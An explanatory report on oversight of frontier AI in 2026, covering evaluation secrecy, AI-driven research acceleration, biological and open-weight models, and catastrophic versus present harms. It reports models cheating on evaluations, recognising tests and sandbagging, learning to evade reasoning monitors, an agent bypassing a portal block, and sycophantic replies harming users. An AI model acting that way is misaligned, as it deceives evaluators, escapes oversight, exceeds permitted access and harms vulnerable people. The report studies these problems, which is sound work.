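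High scores can also mislead, because a model may sometimes get credit for a task it didn't solve. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An evaluator can look for cheating in the transcript, the full record of what the model did, but an outsider who sees only the final score can't.

Publishing a benchmark's method, but not its questions, would help. Esposito and Zhang argue that revealing the questions makes a benchmark less valid, while revealing how its makers choose, review and score them makes it more valid. A company could, for example, disclose how much computation it allowed the model, how many experts reviewed the questions and how it dealt with refusals. The classified American hacking benchmark is the hardest case, because even its method is secret.

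Governments also choose which results to publish. According to Transformer, the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. The following month, CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. It published the second, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), with AISI. These assessments help people decide whether to use the Chinese models, but they provide little information about what CAISI found in unreleased American ones.

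System cards describe some of that work. Transformer notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by CAISI. The cards don't show whether CAISI found fewer problems or reported them only in private.

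## Which capabilities are hardest for outsiders to see?

Most published tests examine models that a company has released or is about to release. AI companies use their newest models in their own research before release, and outsiders learn about this use mainly from what the companies choose to publish. Outsiders also struggle to assess specialised biological models, what people do with cheap models that anyone can download, and any model that can detect when it is being tested.

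### AI research done by AI

Anthropic and OpenAI use AI to help write code, run experiments and design new models. If this makes the next model arrive sooner, and that model does more of the work, progress could keep speeding up. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human help. Because the work happens inside a few companies, outsiders have no product to test, and journalists usually have no victim or incident to report.

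Until late 2026, outsiders had very little data on pretraining loss, which AI companies normally keep secret. Then OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen before, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better.

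GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. The improvement in loss seems small for such a large change in ability. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between 2.7 equally likely options, compared with 2.1 for a model with a loss of 0.76.

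*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for the evaluator METR. Pretraining loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. He doesn't know what the new abilities will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

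The acceleration doesn't prove that AI is doing the research. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and in smaller part to automation, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that public information already explains most of the jump. In its account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi), the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

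Loss also misses everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the equivalent curve for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, and pointed out that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

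| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 would be the most capable of the four models if judged by loss alone, but it came third. A company could therefore make its models far more capable while its published loss curve stayed flat.

METR got a much closer look at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and on about 15 interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks on the work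 and attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

Outsiders can't check the 80 percent. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. If speed is the danger, that is a good reason not to publish them. But Anthropic benefits from the secrecy and also decides how much of it is necessary.

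The speed-up may have a less alarming explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that acceleration. Anthropic's models went through a similar change a year later, so they may have got the same benefit late. nostalgebraist adds that the change is visible in the public index without any internal data.

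thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, disagrees about the public data. In his view, someone who looked only at released models could still argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting acceleration, and the unreleased models rule this out. If nostalgebraist is right, outsiders can see the acceleration but not its cause. If thezvi is right, they can't reliably see either. METR itself says that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

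### Who oversees what companies do with their own models?

Anthropic's threshold for this capability is the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August, the company said it didn't think it had reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had access to the company's data and read a safety threshold less favourably than Anthropic did. Nobody outside could have known this if Anthropic had refused the review, as it was free to do.

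Such access is rare. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that most outside assessments of AI companies use only public information and public products. When a company does grant more access, it usually has a large say in the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

California's law on frontier models covers more of what companies do internally than most rules do. Large developers must publish an account of catastrophic risks that covers their internal use of frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, but the public can't read these summaries. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks,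 but thinks California still has to respond to the new problems recursive self-improvement would create.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, providers should assess risks throughout a model's life, including its development, though lawyers dispute how far the AI Act itself applies before a model is on the market. The American order of June 2026 covers internal models less well, because the government's review comes before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, and a model that never leaves the company might never reach that stage. OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework does cover important agents that the company uses only internally.

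Voluntary promises about internal work are especially hard to verify. In November, Anthropic said it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. It still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had also mentioned a delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Securities law may give outsiders better assurance about a training run than any AI law does.

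There is now fairly good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but only indirect evidence that this causes harm. Nobody has traced a death or a financial loss to research that went too fast. The concern that developers will have less time to check each model before it helps build the next one is reasonable, but it is still only an argument. There is better evidence that internal use can be dangerous for other reasons, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing an internal test.

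### Biological models too small to count

In most of the biological tests they publish, companies check whether a general-purpose chatbot could help someone make a weapon. Researchers train specialised biological models on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and use them to predict what a sequence does or to design a new one. These models can help develop drugs and vaccines, and some could also help a skilled person design a more dangerous pathogen or toxin.

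Many of them escape the main AI laws because of scope thresholds, which determine the models a rule covers. Legislators have mostly set these thresholds by training computation, measured as a number of operations (single additions or multiplications). A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and it used to be a fair guide to how capable a general-purpose model would be.

| Rule | Threshold in operations | What happens above it |
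|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk |
| California's frontier AI law | 10²⁶ | A general-purpose model counts as a frontier model |
| President Biden's 2023 order (revoked in 2025) | 10²⁶ | The developer had to report to the government |
| The same order, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ | The developer had to report to the government |

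Take Evo, a DNA model that the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners released in 2024. It has about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and its developers trained it on about 300 billion letters of DNA. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each parameter and each unit of training data:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.3 × 10²²

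The result is rough because Evo's design differs from the one the rule was made for. But the EU's threshold is about 800 times higher than Evo's total and California's is about 8,000 times higher, so no plausible error would put Evo above either. The special biological threshold in Biden's order is about eight times higher. Evo's much larger successor, Evo 2, has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters, which works out to 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 20 times the biological threshold, so Biden's order would have covered Evo 2, but it is still below the European and Californian thresholds.

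Lowering the thresholds would not fix this, because both laws apply only to general-purpose models. A model that processes and generates only DNA sequences is not general-purpose in the ordinary sense, however much computation went into it. The European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk, but only if the model is general-purpose. Biden's order avoided the problem by explicitly naming biological data. American federal policy has had no comparable threshold for biological models since the order was revoked.

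Small models can still do a lot. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses don't infect people and could help treat bacterial infections. Evo's developers had also excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data. The experiment is good evidence that such models can design working viruses, but weak evidence about how close they are to designing a dangerous one.

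Few developers take even that precaution. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that only 3 percent of 375 biological models had any safeguards. The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, 2025) examined 57 of the most advanced tools and put 13 in the highest category of concern for misuse. Eight of the 13 were fully open, so anyone could download and modify them.

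The 3 percent figure can mislead, because many of the 375 models do harmless things, such as predicting the shape of an ordinary protein, and don't need a safeguard. The 13 high-concern tools are a better guide to the problem, but the rating measures what someone could do with a tool, and no one is known to have used one in an attack.

An attacker would also need equipment and a lot of skill to turn a design into a living organism, which gives other people a chance to intervene. Companies that make DNA to order commonly check requests for dangerous sequences, though many have done so voluntarily. At present, these companies, the developers and a few research groups provide most of the scrutiny. Biological design models are neglected even though biology ranks high on official lists, because the rules and routine tests behind those lists mostly cover language models.

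### Thresholds that miss the frontier

Training computation is also becoming a poorer guide to the capabilities of general-purpose models. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far fewer. On those figures, most would not individually count as frontier models under California's law, though they are among the most capable in the world. Anthropic would still have duties under the law if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but a less prominent developer with equally efficient methods might have none.

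One response is to lower the threshold, and a proposal for American federal legislation would set it at 10²⁵ operations. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues that this would burden smaller developers and give the richest companies an advantage. He puts leading frontier models at about 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the proposed threshold. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that most of Anthropic's models are much closer to it. Sacks is probably right about the burden on small developers, but a threshold near 10²⁷ would leave out most of the models sold by Anthropic, one of the leading companies.

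### Cheap models that catch up

Open-weight models are in one respect the easiest to see, because outsiders can test them for as long as they like and publish the results. What people do with them is harder to see. OpenAI has a record of a criminal's conversations with ChatGPT and may notice the misuse, but no company is in a position to notice if he runs a model on his own computer.

The June 2026 framework leaves most of these models out. R&D World judged in June that cheap open-weight models and small specialised ones fell below the framework's threshold for hacking ability. Semafor, citing Politico's sources, reports that the framework may also exempt lower-cost AI because of its price. That exemption would continue to cover a cheap model even if it became good enough at hacking to cross the threshold.

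Price is also a poor measure of what a model can do. In spring 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $0.87 for a million tokens (words or parts of words) of output from its V4-Pro model, while OpenAI charged $30 for the same amount from GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's model was not as good, but the difference in danger was probably smaller than the 34-fold difference in price.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models took about three months on average to match the best closed ones. It had earlier found that a model small enough to run on one high-end gaming graphics card could match the best models of six to twelve months before. These estimates come from general benchmarks and predate the rapid progress of 2026.

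The lag for a particular dangerous ability can be much longer. In the British and American hacking tests, for example, the Chinese model Kimi K3 never ran its own code on a target, while leading American models did so in about half of the tasks. Epoch AI could compare only released models, so the lag behind the best internal models is longer too. According to Rodriguez, METR's data from Anthropic included three internal models that were better than any the public had seen.

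A lag of the same number of months can also span more releases than it used to. R&D World cites a tracker in which the median gap between a leading company's frontier releases was 49 days in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. A model three months behind would have been about half a release behind in 2023 and almost two releases behind in 2026, although each release may now be a smaller step.

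The lag makes the exemption more defensible for hacking than for biology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government gets a new model 30 days before anyone else, and a downloadable model matches it six months after the new model's release. Defenders then have about seven months to find and fix the flaws that both models can exploit. That is plenty of time to patch a browser, though perhaps not the control system of an old power station, and developing a new vaccine could easily take longer.

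Governments have mostly examined open-weight models after release, as the American centre did with GLM-5.2. The EU's rules on systemic risk apply to open models above its threshold, but neither the AI Office nor the developer can recall copies people have already downloaded.

Evidence of harm from open-weight models is thin, partly because an attacker who uses one leaves no record with its developer. The lack of documented cases should therefore reassure regulators less than it would for a model that runs only on its developer's servers.

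### Models that recognise a test

Every test of a model relies on the assumption that the model will behave in roughly the same way when nobody is testing it, and this assumption is becoming less reliable. In November 2026, Uzay Girit and two colleagues used AI agents to explore 19 alignment tests, which examine a model's propensities, and 36 capability tests. According to METR's *Notes*, recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something about an alignment test looks fake or like a trap.

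A model that can do this could show its full ability in one kind of test and its best behaviour in the other, and its results would look entirely normal. But a model that recognises a test may still behave as it would outside one.

Some invented numbers show why the problem is serious even so. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, evaluators will see it misbehave 2 percent of the time:

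(1 − 0.8) × 10% = 2%

Now suppose that its successor recognises 90 percent of tests and is otherwise identical. The new model is as dangerous as the old one, but evaluators will see it misbehave in only 1 percent of tests. They can't distinguish this from a real improvement using the test results alone, so they may conclude that the developer has halved the problem.

Anthropic's own results are ambiguous in this way. According to IT之家, its larger recent models score lower than its smaller ones on its automated measure of misalignment, where lower is better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan cautioned that the models' growing awareness of tests complicates the comparison. The larger models may really behave better, may be better at noticing the test, or both.

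Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, does the same damage to capability tests. Regulators and companies mostly act on high scores, so a low score lets a company release a model without extra safeguards. A model that hid its abilities could score below OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement, the NSA's threshold for hacking or any company's threshold for biology. Test recognition therefore differs from the other hidden capabilities in that it cannot cause harm alone but limits what anyone can learn about the rest.

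Evaluators have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch it, which worked well for a while. METR found in August 2025 that leading models struggled to evade such monitors. In April 2026, however, it reported that a small amount of extra training made four models better at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, even on unrelated tasks, raising the average success rate from 2.9 to 8.8 percent. That rate is still low, but OpenAI's monitor missed most of Astra's deliberate mistakes, and Kaplan has said that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Pachocki expects that models will become more aware of tests and that the main current methods of checking alignment will work less well.

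There is much less evidence that models sandbag on their own initiative. Astra was following instructions, but the evaluator Apollo Research found in 2024 that some models would deliberately do badly in arithmetic, without being told to, after reading that a high score would lead the developer to remove the skill. The researchers had built these artificial situations to see whether it could happen. No known accident or attack has resulted from a model hiding its abilities in a safety test, but a successful case would be very hard to discover.

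Developers and a few specialist groups do most of the scrutiny. The EU's Code asks providers to reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, and gives sandbagging as an example. OpenAI has promised to study sandbagging but has set no threshold for it. A useful threshold seems hard to set, because the model under test could influence the result.

### Are the hidden capabilities neglected?

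Official lists include all four, which suggests that regulators don't look only at what is visible. OpenAI was tracking self-improvement long before there was public evidence of much acceleration, and biology and hacking are on nearly every list. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that loss of control, perhaps the least visible danger before the summer of 2026, appears in California's law, the EU's Code and a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal.

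For biological and open-weight models, the problem is mostly that officials have named the right danger but written rules that don't cover the models that pose it. The evidence supports this criticism better than the broader claim that officials ignore what they can't see. Legislators could fix the problem without changing their minds about which capabilities matter, for example by writing a separate rule for biological models, as Biden's order did.

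The main gap in scrutiny of AI research inside companies is that outsiders have to trust summaries of evidence they can't read, even though developers have thresholds and California receives reports. A model's ability to recognise tests poses a different problem, because even an evaluator with full legal powers and complete access might not know whether to believe a result.

None of this shows that the hidden capabilities are the most harmful. In all four cases, the strongest evidence is about what models can do, and the evidence of actual harm is thin. But a lack of recorded harm is weak evidence of safety when nobody was in a position to record it. This objection applies most strongly to open-weight models and sandbagging, and less to biological models, because people would notice a large outbreak even if investigators couldn't tell whether a model had helped to cause it.

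Listing a danger may also achieve little if people don't agree on what it is. Stix and colleagues found no common definition of loss of control. The Senate bill's definition includes an AI system operating beyond the scope its designers or operators intended, which could cover the OpenAI agent that got around a block on Australia's Medicare portal. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review that many governments support, uses the term only for situations with no clear path to regaining control, which would exclude the same incident. Officials using the bill's definition have already seen loss of control and can start counting cases, while those using the report's would be preparing for something that has never happened, and the first case might come too late for them to learn from it.

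## Do lists of catastrophic risks neglect harms already happening?

AI already hurts people, and critics complain that official lists mostly cover disasters that haven't happened. One reason is that company frameworks set a severity floor, the minimum size a harm must reach to count. This excludes harms such as a pensioner losing their savings to a fraudster with a cloned voice, a teenager being targeted with sexual deepfakes by a classmate, and qualified applicants being turned away by a hiring program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that existing frameworks put less emphasis on non-consensual intimate images and unlawful surveillance, though both are prominent risks.

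The 2023 *Nature* editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" argued that warnings about extinction draw attention away from real problems. It also argued that they help AI companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that evaluators test general-purpose AI as if every user were a typical adult. Young children can't judge what a chatbot is or who profits from it. Teenagers find it harder than adults to stop doing something rewarding, and some older people become easier to deceive while they still control their savings. The same reply could be harmless to one user and dangerous to another, and a test that ignores age would miss the difference.

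Their examples include a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug, and an insurer accused of using an algorithm to deny care to elderly patients. The argument about age is convincing, but several examples involve older or specialised systems, so better tests of frontier models would not have prevented those harms.

### The case for putting disasters first

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) answered the *Nature* editorial with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less probable it has to be before one can safely ignore it. He thinks wrongly dismissing a catastrophic risk would do far more harm than taking it too seriously, so the burden of proof falls on people who want to set the risk aside. He doesn't want regulators to ignore present harms, and calls the quarrel between the two camps unnecessary.

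Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* that regulators should concentrate on what AI makes newly possible, such as biological weapons in the hands of people with little training. He considers deepfakes, bias and misinformation familiar problems that existing law can handle with modest changes. He thinks the new dangers are the ones being neglected, because legislators around the world have mostly worked on labelling AI-generated media, preventing bias and protecting privacy.

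Frazier and the critics can both be right because they describe different documents. Company frameworks concentrate on catastrophes, while legislators have passed many laws about ordinary harms, such as bans on intimate deepfakes in nearly every American state.

Frazier admits that his rule is hard to apply. He makes an exception for privacy, since AI can infer from a woman's shopping that she is pregnant, and a law based on consent does little to protect her if she never disclosed the pregnancy. One could argue for a similar exception for chatbots that act as companions to millions of teenagers at once. Existing law also has gaps. American platforms have broad immunity for what other people post, so someone who loses money to a deepfake advertisement may be unable to recover it from the site that showed the advertisement.

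*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms might also make later disasters more likely. For instance, people who have learned to distrust officials after seeing many AI-generated falsehoods might ignore a real warning about a pandemic. This is a reason to care about both kinds of harm, but nobody knows how large the effect is, so it doesn't help much in deciding how to divide a budget between them.

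### A thousand expected deaths a year

Expected harm explains how a rare disaster can outweigh a daily problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI capability has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is:

0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 a year

Now suppose that another capability reliably causes 300 deaths a year. By this measure the disaster is more than three times as bad, even though it kills nobody in almost every year. But the ranking depends on the probability:

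| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected deaths a year | Worse than a steady 300 deaths? | Chance of ten years without a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | No | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | Yes | 99.0% |
| 1% | 10,000 | Yes, by far | 90.4% |

If the true probability is a tenth of the first guess, the steady harm becomes three times as bad as the disaster. Ten years without a disaster wouldn't show which probability is right, because that outcome is likely in all three cases. Ruling out a yearly chance of 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence would take about 3,000 years without a disaster, and AI would have to stay the same throughout.

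Experts can disagree by much more than a factor of ten, even about a machine they know well. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers told investigators that they had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. Its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches, according to the physicist Richard Feynman, who surveyed them. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but this was little help in deciding who was right, because even at a risk of 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights is 79 percent.

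Price uses the case to argue that officials facing a new risk have no alternative to rough expert judgements. He also considers the objection that, if tiny probabilities matter, anyone could block a technology by imagining a terrible enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. That is true of the specialists Saeri and colleagues surveyed, but forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, so the objection still has some force.

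Even a reliable probability wouldn't be enough to set priorities. Suppose a regulator could, for the same money, either prevent half of the 300 steady deaths a year or reduce the chance of the disaster by a tenth. The first option would save 150 lives a year and the second an expected 100, so the smaller problem would be the better target. Counting deaths also leaves out most of what the critics care about, since sexual deepfakes and biased hiring rarely cause deaths.

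### What incident databases record

Harms that are already happening might be counted rather than guessed at. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses incident records as evidence of actual harm, alongside model tests for dangerous capabilities and expert judgement for long-term risks. But the two best-known incident databases depend heavily on journalists.

Volunteers submit material to the AI Incident Database, mostly news articles, and human editors decide what counts as an incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents and that 123 named people had sent in 84 percent of all submissions. Most contributors send in cases they happen to read about rather than searching for them.

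The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. A news service supplies groups of articles about AI, and language models sort them into incidents, where AI contributed to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It processes articles in four-day windows, so a death and the lawsuit that follows months later can be counted as two incidents.

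A harm has to pass six steps to enter a database, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Somebody has to notice it, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition of an incident. Small differences at each step add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of cases of one harm survive each step, compared with 50 percent for another:

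0.9⁶ ≈ 53%, but 0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

If the two harms were equally common, the first would appear about 34 times as often in the database. A shocking reply from an American chatbot is likely to be recorded, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't be, because no single applicant can see the pattern.

Slow harms are also easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that a growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone would report. The accounts in the study all come from journalists, lawyers, regulators or platforms, and none from the children themselves.

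Rising totals are also hard to interpret. Stanford's AI Index counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, which Williams and Scurrell cite as evidence of accelerating harm. But the count could rise simply because more people used AI or journalists became more interested in it, and it could fall without any drop in harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that individual failures stop being news as AI becomes routine, and that this underreporting probably outweighs the effect of greater public attention.

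The databases are therefore a poor way to test whether regulators follow headlines instead of harm, because headlines also affect the incident count. Compulsory reports might eventually help, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that definitions and reporting practices are still inconsistent. European and Californian laws require companies to send reports to officials, but the officials don't have to publish them.

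Companies can still use incident records to learn that a harm exists. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and models, used several incident databases to identify possible hazards. Its safety framework lists discrimination at scale alongside cyberattacks and weapons, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). So a framework for frontier AI can include the harms that critics worry about.

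### What companies tell their investors

Companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. They can be sued for misleading investors, so they should be more careful in these filings than in a press release. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the filings mention the kinds of harm that AI systems have gone on to cause.

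They collected 9,001 incidents from three databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Language models sorted both into the 24 risk types that the experts had ranked, and agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from both before and after the event:

| When did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
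| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Disclosure varied greatly by type of harm. Filings disclosed the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as false answers, crashes and security holes, but for only 2 percent (four of 169 incidents) of what the researchers call social system harms. These include disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, and concentration of power.

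Two incidents at Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the difference. In November 2024, its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had already warned investors about. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet did not mention this type of risk in its filings before or afterwards.

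Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose a harm when somebody can make them pay for it. A driver injured by a faulty car can sue its maker, but a society with fewer independent newspapers has no obvious claim against a search engine. Fraud also fits this explanation. Filings omitted the relevant risk for 42 percent of fraud incidents. In most of these incidents, an outsider had misused the company's system and the victims bore the loss.

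The filings have improved in some respects. The share of incidents with an undisclosed risk type fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. Social system harms are the exception. Filings have missed 67 of the 70 incidents of this kind since the start of 2024.

The study measures what companies tell investors in their filings, and regulators may pay attention to different harms. The incidents also come from databases that rely on news reports, and the sample leaves out private companies such as OpenAI. Misuse by criminals and other malicious actors makes up 43 percent of all incidents but only 8 percent of the matched ones, often because the records don't name the company behind the AI system. The study therefore contains little evidence about fraud and sexual deepfakes, which are central to the critics' case.

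Investor disclosures seem to miss different harms from those that safety frameworks miss. The frameworks set a minimum severity, which excludes harms that are small individually, even if the victims are easy to identify. Investor disclosures mostly omit harms that may be large but have no identifiable victim who could sue.

### Chatbots and mental health

If regulators and companies wait for public tragedies before acting, the way they dealt with people who confide in chatbots should show it. Readers can reconstruct much of the sequence of events from OpenAI's own publications.

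Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models not to give instructions for self-harm and to direct people towards help. It was slower to test for less obvious problems, such as users becoming dependent on a chatbot or having their delusions encouraged. In February 2024, a 14-year-old died by suicide after growing attached to an AI companion made by another company. After an update in April 2025, ChatGPT flattered its users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and acknowledged the risks to mental health in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had discussed flattery for a while but had no specific way to track it, according to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025).

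In late August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it had planned to wait before saying more about users in distress, but had changed its mind because of "recent heartbreaking cases". It also admitted that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations, which are presumably common among people who have become attached to a chatbot.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that emotional reliance and mental health emergencies would become part of its standard safety tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared two versions of ChatGPT's default model. A score of 1 would mean that no reply broke OpenAI's rules:

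| Test | August 2025 version | October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm: stated intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm: instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania (new test) | 0.273 | 0.926 |

OpenAI ran the two new tests on the August version after releasing it, because the tests didn't exist at the time of release. That version did far worse on them than on the self-harm tests, which OpenAI already used. The comparison exaggerates the danger, because OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its models handled badly. But the scores rose so much in seven weeks that the company could probably have made many of these improvements sooner if it had been measuring the problem. Georgetown Law (2025) questioned how independent OpenAI's clinical advisers were and whether its future figures would be comparable.

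Protection against self-harm came early, but tests for dependence and delusions came after harm had become public. The public cases may have sped up those tests without causing them, since OpenAI had said at GPT-5's launch that it was working on better tests of emotional distress.

Legal action came later still. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026), the eight say that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports OpenAI's response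 that no system is perfect and that it has introduced protections for young users. Dozens of private lawsuits preceded the states' cases, and no court has found the allegations to be true, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

The FTC also confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry that began that summer, according to CBS News. The agency reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, so the inquiry isn't only about mental health.

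The lawsuits partly support Frazier. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, point out that the states did not wait for federal AI rules, because an old law against misleading consumers gave them a way to act. But they sued more than two years after the 14-year-old's death, and a lawsuit can only compensate families for a death that a test might have helped prevent. According to Report.az's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), the states also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values, which suggests that officials can act on present harms while also worrying about future ones.

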